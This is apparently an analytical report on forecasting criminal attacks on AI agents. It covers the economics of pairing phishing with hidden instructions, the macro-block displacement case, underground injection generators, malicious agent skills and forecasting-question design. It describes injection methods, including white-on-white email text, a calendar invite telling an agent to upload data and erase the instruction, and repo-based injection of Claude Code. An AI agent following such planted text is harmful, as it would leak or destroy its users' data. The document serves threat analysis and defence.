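### Adding agents without giving up phishing

An attacker can put a phishing link and hidden instructions for an agent in the same email. In the worked example, this would bring in $10,000 from people and up to $16,000 from agents, using one mailing list and one set of servers. If the hidden text adds $1,000 to the cost of a campaign, each of the 400 agent successes needs to be worth only $2.50, instead of $25.

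The attacker also recovers the $30,000 switching cost much more easily by adding agents to phishing than by replacing phishing with them. When agents replaced phishing and p fell by 10% after each campaign, the attacker never earned the $30,000 back. With the same decline, an attacker who adds agents earns $16,000 and $14,400 from them in the first two campaigns, which covers the switching cost.

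The hidden text could make mail filters block more of the emails, though. If p is 2%, the combined email earns more than plain phishing unless the text reduces total successes by more than about 62%. If p is only 0.2%, agents add $1,600, and a reduction of about 14% cancels that gain. Combining methods can also lower the attacker's returns when both target the agent, as in the *SEA* experiments, where injected orders reduced the average theft.

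Criminals seem to have added Macs to existing malware operations. eWeek's *Infected Mac Computers Worth 43 Cents in Cyber-underworld* quotes a researcher who thought affiliate networks, which pay others to spread malware, had probably existed for some time and "simply added the Mac". The fake documentation site that Zscaler found already targeted both people and agents.

The difference affects the forecast number of conventional attacks more than the forecast share of attacks that target agents. In a group of 100 identical phishers, for example, ten might start attacking agents.

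| | Ten replace phishing | Ten add agents to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful phishing attacks | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Successful attacks on agents | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Agents' share | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The shares are nearly the same in both cases, but phishing falls by 10% in the first and does not change in the second. A defender who expects displacement and cuts spending on email security would be wrong in the second case. The forecast also needs a rule for whether to count an email once or twice when it both deceives a person and hijacks that person's agent.

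### Induced trades and the attacker's profit

Published figures for v are rare, and it is easy to mistake the money an agent moves for the money an attacker earns. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) includes a cost-benefit table that shows the difference. Wang and Saxena fed false reports about 15 US stocks to a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model. The false reports changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for prompt injections. Two short reports, about a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, worked every time on all 15 stocks.

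In the four-way classification, false news aimed at a trading agent looks more like a conventional method used against an agent than an AI-specific one, because it contains no instructions for the model and people fall for it too. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

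| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating a false post | under $0.01 | Estimated from model prices |
| Trades induced per agent | about $16,000 | Measured in a replay of past prices |
| Price movement cost per agent | $5 to $20 | Estimated |
| Attacker's profit from N agents | N × $10 | Estimated, and requires capital and a broker |

The $16,000 is the value of the shares the agent traded, about 80% of the $20,000 it could spend. None of it goes to the attacker. To profit, an attacker has to trade ahead of the agents and gain from the price movement they cause, which requires capital, a brokerage account and speed. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has none of these, and their estimated return of $10 per agent is for a better-equipped attacker. Counting the $16,000 as profit would overstate that return by a factor of 1,600.

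If v is $10, an attacker needs 600 agents to act on one post to gain the $6,000 in the worked example. Even $10 may be too high for large companies, because the estimate is based on a thinly traded stock, whose price moves more easily. In the experiment, each false report went straight into the agent's news feed, so the results can't be used to estimate r.

The cost of under a cent is also incomplete, because it covers writing the post but not building an account that news feeds will pick up. The attacker also has to tailor each post. A report that named another company changed the agent's decision only 7% of the time, and removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero.

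Victims don't necessarily lose money. When an agent traded $10,000 of its owner's money over two months of past prices, repeated false signals to buy left the account $1,309 better off on average than without the attack. Most of that gain came from one stock. Repeated false reports of an arrest cost the account $309 on average. Someone forecasting losses can't count every changed decision as a loss, because the result depends on how prices move afterward.

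### Spies and criminals who have to guess

Cash is a poor measure of what a spy gains. A spy may value a year's access to one official's mailbox more than a thousand stolen payments, but also has more to lose if someone notices the attempt. Allodi and colleagues model only mass attackers, not the specialised groups that study a few valuable targets.

In an example with invented numbers, an intelligence service emails 20 officials, half of whom have a suitable agent. If p is 2%, the expected number of successes is 0.2, and if access is worth the equivalent of $1 million, the expected gain is $200,000. If each email has a 5% chance of exposing the operation and each exposure costs $300,000, the expected loss is $300,000 and the operation isn't worthwhile. At a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss falls to $60,000, leaving a return of $140,000 before running costs. For this attacker, avoiding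 detection when an attack fails can matter more than a small increase in p.

Criminals also have to decide without knowing p or v, though they can estimate p with a small trial. In the worked example, 10,000 messages would reach 200 suitable agents and succeed against four of them on average, with less than a 2% chance of no successes. The trial is informative only if the attacker can see the successes.

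A trial is much less useful for estimating v when a few successes bring in most of the money. Suppose that one success in 100 yields $3,010 and the others yield $10 each, for an average of $40. If a trial produces four successes, there is a 96% chance that each will yield only $10. The attacker would then estimate v at $10, below the $25 break-even value, and abandon a profitable method. If one of the four yielded $3,010, the attacker would estimate v at $760, which is far too high.

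Other criminals may copy whichever attack they hear about, and sellers of tools have a reason to advertise one that succeeded by luck. When a kit for making Mac malware went on sale, O'Donnell said in Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* that attackers were "testing the waters". Because many criminals use the same tools and hear the same rumours, they could start attacking agents at about the same time, either before the average attack is profitable or well after it becomes so.

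## Tracking what could move attackers toward agents

The two clearest published explanations of why attackers have been slow to target agents both concern incentives, but they imply different triggers for change. Proofpoint suspects that targeting people still works too well for criminals to change, but it expects more of them to try agents as organisations adopt more AI applications worth attacking. In April 2026, Google predicted that injection attacks would grow because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers have begun automating their work with AI, which lowers the cost of an attack.

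In the profit model, Proofpoint's explanation is mainly about how much phishing earns, and Google's is about how much an attack on an agent earns. If Proofpoint is right, the sign to watch for is conventional attacks starting to fail. If Google is right, attacks on agents could grow while phishing stays just as profitable, especially if criminals do both.

Google's point about automation is the weaker of its two, because AI also reduces the work needed for conventional attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a team of AI agents to compromise these credentials. If AI saves equal work on both kinds of attack, attackers gain no new reason to switch. Automation would favour attacks on agents only if it saved more work on those attacks, for example by rewriting and testing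 injected text.

### Eight factors and how to measure them

The number of deployed agents limits how many an attacker can reach, but only agents that read outside content and have a tool useful to an attacker matter. Nobody seems to publish a count of those. The closest 2026 figure may be ESET's count of scanned agent skills, which grew almost fifteenfold between March and May. That growth suggests a shift toward attacking agents, but it partly reflects changes in ESET's own scanning. A yearly survey of the same companies, with the same question each time, would be a better indicator.

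Permissions and payment powers determine what a hijacked agent is worth to an attacker. The 2026 IRONSCALES figure of 30% for agents that can reach finance, billing or payment systems comes from a single survey, so it can't show a trend. Such agents may also still need a person's approval to pay. The figures to track are the share of agents that can pay without approval and their usual spending limits. That share has probably been rising if Google is right that agents have become more valuable targets, but Google gives no number.

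Shared models and tools could move attackers toward agents because one attack can be reused against many victims, although sharing also speeds up repairs. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that most AI tools use the same interface, so a single scanner can find model servers, company gateways and tool servers. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files, none of which requires a model to misinterpret its input.

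The attack success rate depends on both the reliability of attacks and the defences on agents. Anthropic's published rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5, which suggests attackers have less reason to target agents. But automated attackers have improved too, and an attacker can look for people who still run older models. Suppose 80% of agents use a model that follows 0.2% of injections and 20% use an older one that follows 8% (invented figures). The average rate is 1.76%, and the older model accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Halving the newer model's rate would lower the average only to 1.68%. A forecaster therefore needs success rates weighted by how many people use each model, which developers' results for their latest releases don't provide.

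Ready-made attack tools lower the cost of switching to attacks on agents. The injection generators that Proofpoint found on criminal forums start at about $150 a month. At the $40 per success assumed in the earlier worked example, four successes would pay for a month's subscription, but the subscription doesn't include a way to collect the money. The number of sellers, their prices and their renewal rates would all be useful indicators, but only the price is public, and it suggests a shift toward agents.

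Criminals also need ways to make money from access, and for AI services the clearest way is to resell it. According to ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, a Finnish report on research by the security company Check Point, one operation collected nearly 3,000 working API keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a criminal data dump with thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI providers. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief with one can skip the password and the second factor.

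This market rewards ordinary theft. Copying a key from a developer's laptop isn't an attack on an agent unless an agent uses that key, and the thief doesn't need prompt injection to get it. The market therefore gives criminals a reason to target AI accounts, but it provides little evidence about whether they can profit from instructions hidden in an email.

Stronger defences on conventional targets would push attackers to look elsewhere, but there is little sign yet that conventional attacks are getting harder. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) attributes 43.9% of the incidents its responders handled in 2025 to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication. Harder attacks should also mean fewer victims and more expensive access to hacked companies, but Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports the opposite, based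 on data from the security company ZeroFox. Ransomware and extortion gangs claimed about 718 victims a month through October 2026, up from 573 a month in 2025. Basic access to a company's network averaged about $1,427 in early 2023 and sold for under $500 by the third quarter of 2026.

However, the price evidence is mixed. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found higher asking prices on five forums in the second half of 2025. Sellers in Rapid7's sample were concentrating on larger organisations, which could explain the difference. ZeroFox also found that administrator credentials still averaged about $8,000.

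Attackers are switching methods, but mostly to other conventional ones. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service doubled to 28% in the third quarter. Voice phishing attempts over Microsoft Teams rose nearly tenfold from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to ZeroFox.

The last column of the table suggests a change in each factor that should raise a forecast for attacks on agents.

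| Factor | Direction in 2026 | Change that would raise the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents deployed | Toward agents | Repeated surveys find many more agents reading outside email |
| Permissions and payments | Probably toward agents | Widely used products let agents pay without approval by default |
| Shared models and tools | Toward agents, with faster repairs | One injected text harms many companies |
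| Reliability of attacks | Unclear | Cheap models can break the newest agents |
| Ready-made tools | Toward agents | Several sellers survive for a year and customers renew |
| Turning access into money | Toward AI accounts | Criminals offer to cash out payments made by hijacked agents |
| Conventional defences | Toward staying with conventional attacks | Victim numbers fall while access prices rise |
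| Defences on agents | Away from agents | Success rates on widely used models stop falling |

### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

Displacement is attackers' movement to another method or target after a defence makes the old one less profitable. It was unusually easy to measure in 2022. Email attackers had long relied on macros, small programs inside Office documents that could install malware once the recipient agreed to run them. Microsoft announced default blocks on an older type of Excel macro (XL4) in October 2021 and on VBA macros in February 2022. The VBA block was fully in place by July 2022, according to CyberScoop.

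The VBA block depended on the Mark of the Web, a tag that identifies a file as coming from the internet. Attackers could avoid the block by putting the document inside a container, such as an ISO or RAR file, because the container carried the tag but the document inside did not. They could also start the malware without a document, using a container or a Windows shortcut (an LNK file).

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* measured the change in email campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand.

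| Attachment | Change in campaigns, October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | down about 66% |
| Containers and shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
| ISO files | up over 150% |
| LNK files | up 1,675% |
| HTML files | more than doubled, from a low level |

The rise for LNK files is less dramatic than it looks, because an increase of almost 18 times could mean going from four campaigns to 71. The use of VBA macros fell sharply, from just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly. But one large group can distort such counts. Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy.

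The decline lasted, and Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that campaigns with macros fell by nearly 66% in 2022 and had almost disappeared by early 2023. This figure covers a different period from the first but comes from the same company's data, so it isn't independent confirmation. IBM's researchers did see a decline in their own data, with 93% less spam containing VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022.

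The percentages can't show how much of the old activity moved to the new file types. If there were 100 macro campaigns at the start, a 66% fall removed 66. A 175% rise in container and shortcut campaigns would have added 35 if there were 20 to begin with, about half the number lost, or 70 if there were 40, slightly more than the number lost.

Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, before Microsoft had finished introducing the VBA block, so some of the fall was probably due to attackers responding to the announcements. A forecaster should therefore track announced defences as well as those already in force.

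It was harder to predict where attackers would go next. Proofpoint's researchers had thought XLL files, which add functions to Excel, might replace macros, but their use rose only slightly. Later, Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found no reliable technique that all attackers had adopted. One group would try a technique, and others would copy it weeks or months later. According to Cybersecurity Dive, two known groups were the first to use HTML smuggling, which hides malicious code in a web file attached to an email, and others took it up after October 2022.

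The macro case shows that attackers can change methods within months when a profitable one stops working, but not that they would move to agents. The replacements still arrived by email and needed a person to open them, so an attacker could keep the same mailing lists and much of the same malware. Attacking agents requires writing new text, testing it against models and perhaps finding a new way to collect money.

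The trigger would also be different. Microsoft could block macros for most Office users by changing a default, but no company can stop people from giving away passwords with a similar change. Organisations adopt phishing-resistant logins one at a time, so attackers have longer to find other victims. The macro case may be a better guide to how attackers would switch from one method of attacking agents to another. For instance, if developers learned to block hidden text in emails, attackers might put it in calendar invitations.

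### What criminals discuss and sell

Proofpoint found sellers on closed forums offering separate generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injected instructions. It examined samples of the output, including an email with white text on a white background and an invitation with an instruction for the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction. A PDF with injected text triggered no warnings on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Proofpoint also found criminals planning to put such text in online advertisements, for example in the description attached to an image.

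These samples prove the tools exist, but Proofpoint doesn't say how many people bought the tools or whether a purchase led to a theft. Proofpoint had not seen hidden-text injection used regularly or at large scale.

Bitsight, a security company, followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports how often the posts mentioned various topics.

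| Topic | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | up roughly 75% |
| AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP | up 67% |
| All AI topics | up 45% |
| Phishing | down 8.5% |
| Branded criminal chatbots | down 8.7% |
| Ransomware | down 49% |

The 67% rise partly reflects the growth in all talk about AI. If all AI discussion grew by 45%, the agent group's share of it grew by only about 15% (1.67/1.45). The group also combines posts about attacking agents with posts about using agents as tools. For example, these forums advertise an autonomous hacking agent that runs on stolen API keys, and a post about it could count toward the 67% even though it has nothing to do with hijacking someone else's agent. Separate counts for indirect prompt injection would be much more useful.

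Mentions of ransomware fell by about half in the same months that gangs were claiming more victims, so changes in talk can be a poor guide to changes in activity. ZeroFox recorded at least 2,381 ransomware and extortion incidents in the third quarter of 2026, about 14% above its previous record. These are the gangs' own claims, and some are probably exaggerated, but such a high total would be unlikely if real attacks had halved.

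Criminals had moved many conversations to private channels. Public listings of access to hacked companies fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026. Authorities seized two major forums, XSS and RAMP, during that period, and ZeroFox thinks the brokers who sell this access moved their sales to private channels. If experienced criminals also discuss attacks on agents in private, public posts could understate their interest in such attacks.

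Forum counts can also change too quickly to reflect what criminals are doing. Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* reports that the security company Flashpoint saw discussion of illicit AI use grow by 1,500% between November and December 2025. It's hard to believe that criminal use of AI also grew 16-fold in a month.

Branded criminal chatbots, which sellers have advertised since 2023, are a useful comparison. Sellers promoted WormGPT and FraudGPT as AI models without safety rules, and both drew a lot of attention from the press and security companies. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related threads from underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025 and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They found people asking for free access and speculating about the future of hacking, but no significant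 evidence of users describing success with these tools.

Many of the products weren't what their sellers claimed. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says that recent WormGPT variants share no code with the original and are often thin layers over ordinary commercial models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* instead describes a market that has settled around a few lasting sellers. A breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users, which shows there was certainly demand but not that the product helped them commit crimes.

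Hughes and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because it comes from forums rather than organised crime groups or governments, and it ends before the injection generators appeared. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that some criminals may experiment without posting about it, and those who succeed have little reason to tell competitors. The lack of success stories therefore weakens the case for widespread use but doesn't rule it out.

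Hughes and colleagues also describe an earlier model of how a criminal technique grows. The technique needs the right preconditions, low enough barriers to entry and a way to scale up. It then has to get past bottlenecks and defenders, after which competition limits its growth. A $150 generator lowers the barrier to entry but doesn't help with the later stages, where criminals often struggle with tedious work such as handling customers and collecting money.

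Email filters would provide stronger evidence than forum posts. If a company such as Proofpoint recorded a generator's characteristic text and then found it in messages from many unrelated senders, that would show that buyers were using the tool. Buyers' complaints about specific failed thefts would also show that people had tried.

### The smallest-step view

Attackers might shift to targeting agents without relying much on prompt injection. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells protection for agents, expects them to change their existing methods as little as possible. His *Predicting The First Wave of Attacks Against Agentic Systems* includes compromised accounts and supply-chain attacks in the first wave, along with accidents that involve no attacker. He considers sophisticated prompt injection a real threat but "unlikely to happen today".

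His main example is the ransomware attack on the casino company MGM. The attackers phoned the IT help desk, posed as an employee and got the employee's login reset. They then used that person's applications to move through the company's systems, steal six terabytes of data and encrypt machines. If the employee had also had AI agents, the intruders could have asked them to find the valuable files. They would not have needed to trick a model with hidden text, because the request would have come from the employee's own account.

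Attackers could also compromise agents through ordinary flaws in the systems around them. Rebholz's *You Don't Need Prompt Injection to Compromise Agentic Systems* cites research by two security companies. XM Cyber found that default settings in Google's Vertex AI let users with few permissions gain those of a more powerful service account. AppOmni found that someone without a login could impersonate any user of the business platform ServiceNow and run AI workflows, for example to copy data out. Both findings came from researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible but not that attackers have chosen to use them.

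Several attacks fit his prediction better. The security company Acronis found more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and password stealers (Help Net Security, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026). A malware campaign called FakeGit used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as AI skills or tool servers. The attackers already had a way to spread malware and added fake agent products as bait. The Salesloft Drift token theft also fits, and by June 2026 attackers had stolen tokens from two other vendors, Gainsight and Klue.

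Rebholz has a commercial interest in this view because Evoke monitors what agents do, and he criticises competing products that filter the text agents read. But the evidence from Acronis and others doesn't depend on him, and the macro case also supports the idea that attackers choose nearby substitutes.

Rebholz's prediction is hard to test because it has no date or probability and doesn't say when the first wave would end. It also depends on what counts as a small step. For a criminal who already sends phishing emails, buying a generator and adding a hidden paragraph may be less work than building a malicious skill. Attackers could then follow his principle and still make prompt injection common sooner than he expects.

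Some attacks combine conventional and AI-specific methods. Bitsight describes a demonstration in which 0DIN researchers used a normal-looking code repository and indirect prompt injection to get Claude Code to open a remote connection to a developer's machine. Such attacks can count toward a rise in prompt injection if they meet the definition of an AI-specific attack, and otherwise support the smallest-step view.

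| Observation | Favours the smallest-step view | Favours a rise in prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| How confirmed attacks on agents begin | Stolen tokens, malicious packages or faulty settings | Text that a model followed |
| Contents of malicious skills | Mostly ordinary malware | More skills that contain only instructions |
| What criminals keep buying | Session tokens, keys and access to vendors | Injection generators |
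| After models become harder to inject | Attacks on agents continue at the same rate | Attacks fall or move to weaker models |

The last observation may be the most informative, because it doesn't depend on investigators classifying each case correctly. The others are biased towards Rebholz's view. Antivirus software can recognise a trojan inside a skill, and a stolen token may leave a suspicious login in the records, but a successful injection can look like normal activity. Early counts could therefore show far more conventional attacks on agents even if prompt injection were equally common. Comparing a source's figures with its own earlier ones reduces this problem, provided its ability to detect each kind of attack hasn't changed.

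## Writing the question and setting a probability

Before giving a probability, a forecaster has to turn a claim such as "Attackers will target AI agents" into a question that a believer and a sceptic would settle the same way. The claim is already true if it means that somebody has tried, because criminals have uploaded thousands of malicious skills for agents to load, but it is false if it means that most attackers have switched to targeting agents.

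A forecasting question about cyberattacks needs an event, a threshold, a named source, a date and a rule for mixed cases. The description of the event should specify which classes of attack count and whether failed attempts do. The threshold should be high enough that one odd case can't decide the answer. The date has to cover both when the attacks happen and when the source must be published, because breach reports come out months after the period they describe.

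A simple causal test works fairly well for mixed cases. An attack counts as AI-specific if it would have failed had the model ignored the attacker's text. The postmark-mcp theft doesn't count, because the added code copied every email regardless of what the model did. An email with both a phishing link and hidden instructions counts only if the agent's action caused the loss. The question also needs a default for cases where the published account leaves the cause unclear. "Doesn't count" is the safer default, but it makes a No more likely, and forecasters should allow for that.

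### A question for each quantity

| Quantity | Loose version | Version that people can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Will prompt injection on websites surge? | Will a scan of half of Common Crawl's October 2027 snapshot, by Khodayari and colleagues' method, confirm at least 300 pages with instructions to steal or destroy data? Void if nobody publishes such a scan by 30 June 2028. |
| Successes | Will a major company be hacked through its AI agent? | Will company filings, court records or regulators' decisions published in 2027 name at least five organisations that lost data or money because an agent followed an outsider's planted text? Contests and authorised tests don't count. |
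| Losses | Will attacks on AI agents cost billions? | Will a filing, court record or regulator's decision published by 31 December 2028 show that a single attack on an agent in 2027, by any method, took at least $1 million from one victim, before any recovery? |
| Share | Will agents become hackers' top target? | Will Verizon's 2028 *Data Breach Investigations Report* attribute at least 1% of confirmed breaches to prompt injection? |

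The threshold of 300 pages can be compared with a rough baseline. About 1.1% of the instances in the October 2025 study were attempts at theft or destruction. If the 9,676 pages found in the crawl had the same mix as the whole collection, roughly 107 of them would have contained such attempts. The word "surge" provides no baseline, and website owners could cause a surge by planting more anti-crawler text.

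People would disagree about whether "hacked through its AI agent" covers a case like Salesloft Drift, where attackers stole tokens and no model misinterpreted its input. "Cost" could mean the money an agent moved, the money the victim lost or a vendor's estimate for the whole economy. The "top target" depends on how incidents are counted, as the seven incidents classified earlier showed.

### What forecasting platforms have asked

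Forecasting sites have mostly asked about attackers' use of AI. Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, asked whether a major cyberattack "that uses LLMs in some important way" would occur before 30 September 2024. Its 32 forecasters settled on 35%, with a spread from 25% to 63%, and the question resolved No. Some of that spread may reflect different readings of "important", since a phishing email polished by a chatbot could arguably qualify. A later edition, copied to the play-money betting site Manifold as *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, defined "major" by criteria such as a death or $10 million in damage, and also resolved No.

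Forecasters gave lower probabilities to questions with higher thresholds. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure has a useful list of exclusions, including blocked attempts, most disruptions under two hours and attacks without "substantial AI involvement". The crowd's last forecast was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened.

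A few Manifold questions come closer to agents as victims.

| Question | Probability | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* | 21% | April 2026 |
| *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* during 2026, with losses above $100 million? | 25% | May 2026 |
| *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* and prompt injection, by January 2027 | 51% | September 2025 |

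The 21% is the probability that a company worth over $10 billion suffers damage from an agent that its own insiders activated without meaning any harm, such as a customer service agent that deletes a database by accident. An agent hijacked by an outsider might also qualify, but the 21% is not the probability of a hijacking alone. The loss-of-control question also fails to separate hijackings from accidents, because a hijacked agent operates "in ways not intended by its developers". Only seven people had traded in the first market, so one confident trader could have moved the price a long way.

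The 51% probability looks much too high. The predicted outcome requires an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) that researchers haven't shown how to break. Google DeepMind's automated attackers have since broken three leading open-weight models in 99% of scenarios.

Manifold users listed "any incident involving prompt injection in production" among the options in *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*. That option could resolve Yes after so little harm that we would learn almost nothing about risk. The page's definition of a cybersecurity incident is better because it requires the AI to be the confirmed direct cause, excludes flaws fixed before they did damage, and doesn't count a leaked system prompt as sensitive data.

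None of these markets gives a forecaster a ready-made probability for attacks on agents by outsiders.

### Base rates from earlier technologies

A base rate is how often similar things have happened. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that attackers had tried to exploit 6.4% of 192,035 published software vulnerabilities between July 2016 and December 2022. A forecaster could apply this rate to published injection techniques, but fewer than six in 100 would probably be detected in real attacks, even if criminals used them just as often. This is because security sensors recognise known exploits by their signatures and have no equally reliable way to recognise text written to manipulate an AI agent. The 6.4% figure also doesn't measure how many victims each technique would have.

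Comparing attackers' past shifts from one target or method to another has the opposite problem, because there are so few of them. Attackers abandoned Office macros within months, took years to build up Mac malware and apparently got little from branded criminal chatbots. If only the macro shift counts as fast, the observed rate is one in three, or 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. That interval also assumes the three cases are a random sample, when people remember them because they were striking. Earlier shifts are more useful for learning what speeds or slows a change than for estimating its probability.

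### Extending a trend

Google found 32% more malicious injections in its web scans in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the count kept growing at that rate every quarter, it would roughly triple in a year (1.32<sup>4</sup> ≈ 3.0).

The reliability of this estimate depends on the counts, which Google didn't publish. For two independent counts a and b, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b). If the counts had been 100 and 132, the standard error would be 0.133, and the 95% range for the quarterly ratio would be 1.32 × e<sup>±1.96 × 0.133</sup>, or about 1.02 to 1.71. Raising both ends to the fourth power gives the yearly range.

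| Assumed counts | Quarterly ratio | Yearly ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 33 | 0.79 to 2.22 | 0.4 to 24 |
| 100 and 132 | 1.02 to 1.71 | 1.07 to 8.6 |
| 2,500 and 3,300 | 1.25 to 1.39 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

So with small counts, the same 32% would be compatible with a fall of more than half or a 24-fold rise.

The ranges cover only chance variation in the counts, not differences in crawl size. They depend on each case being independent, but one person can copy the same text onto dozens of pages. They also depend on constant growth. If the quarterly growth rate kept halving, from 32% to 16%, 8% and 4%, the yearly ratio would be 1.7.

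The answer to the question about 300 pages depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Starting from 107 pages in October 2025, a threefold yearly rise would give nearly 1,000 by October 2027, and a Yes would look almost certain. At the bottom of the middle row's range, there would be only about 123 pages, and the answer would be No. Growth measured using Google's definition may not apply to Khodayari and colleagues' count at all. A forecaster might reasonably start near 60% and wait for a third scan with published counts, which would help far more than fitting a more sophisticated curve.

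### Expert judgement and its vocabulary

Governments often express expert judgement in set phrases. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, ties each phrase to a range of likelihoods on a government "probability yardstick", so that one reader doesn't take "likely" to mean 55% while another takes it to mean 90%. The NCSC judged that attackers will "almost certainly" exploit the extra openings created as organisations connect AI to their systems and data. It said attackers can already do this through direct and indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks.

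The statement gives a clear probability for a loosely defined event. It would be true if one attack exploited an ordinary bug in an AI product, or if a thousand mail agents were hijacked. To cover attacks on agents, the NCSC would need a separate judgement for each class of attack, with a threshold and a public source. Providing a public source could be difficult because the NCSC's assessments draw partly on classified intelligence, which may make them better informed but means outsiders can't always check them.

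Most of the assessment concerns attackers who use AI. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that this use would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". Prompt injection belongs to a different class, attacks on AI systems, but a reader could easily take the NCSC's judgement to mean that it won't matter.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a more structured way to gather judgement. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the protocol with nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached.

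Their results show weaknesses in the method. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually report a wide range, but the correlation between the guess's distance from the others and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. A panel on attacks against agents would have the same disagreement and less data, and many of the people qualified to join it work for companies that sell the defences.

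### Splitting an attack into steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, gathered those estimates for a model of how AI helps attackers. For each of nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, the expected yearly harm is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers divided each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied the probabilities of succeeding at each stage, given success at the one before. They first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A simulation drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of outcomes for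 each scenario.

The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which the model also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when estimates are multiplied together. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

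In seven of the nine scenarios, AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk. It lowered the estimate for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the model's ranges being narrower than the baseline's. Its estimates were also based on the assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

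Their model covers AI as the attacker's tool, so attacks on agents would need their own scenarios. These could use the five steps from the earlier field-rate example. Attack success rates on the models people actually use would have to replace the hacking benchmarks. The model would also need a factor for defences, which the researchers left out. This omission would be serious for agents because a developer's fixes can reach every user quickly.

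The hardest problem is setting the baseline. The researchers measure AI's effect as a multiple of the baseline, and they acknowledge that this helps little when the baseline is zero. Almost no thefts by indirect prompt injection have been confirmed, so a forecaster would have to estimate the number of attackers directly, and experts disagreed most about this kind of quantity.

### Statistical prediction

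The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) avoids much of this guesswork because it has millions of past observations. Each day, it gives every catalogued software vulnerability a probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes the scores for free.

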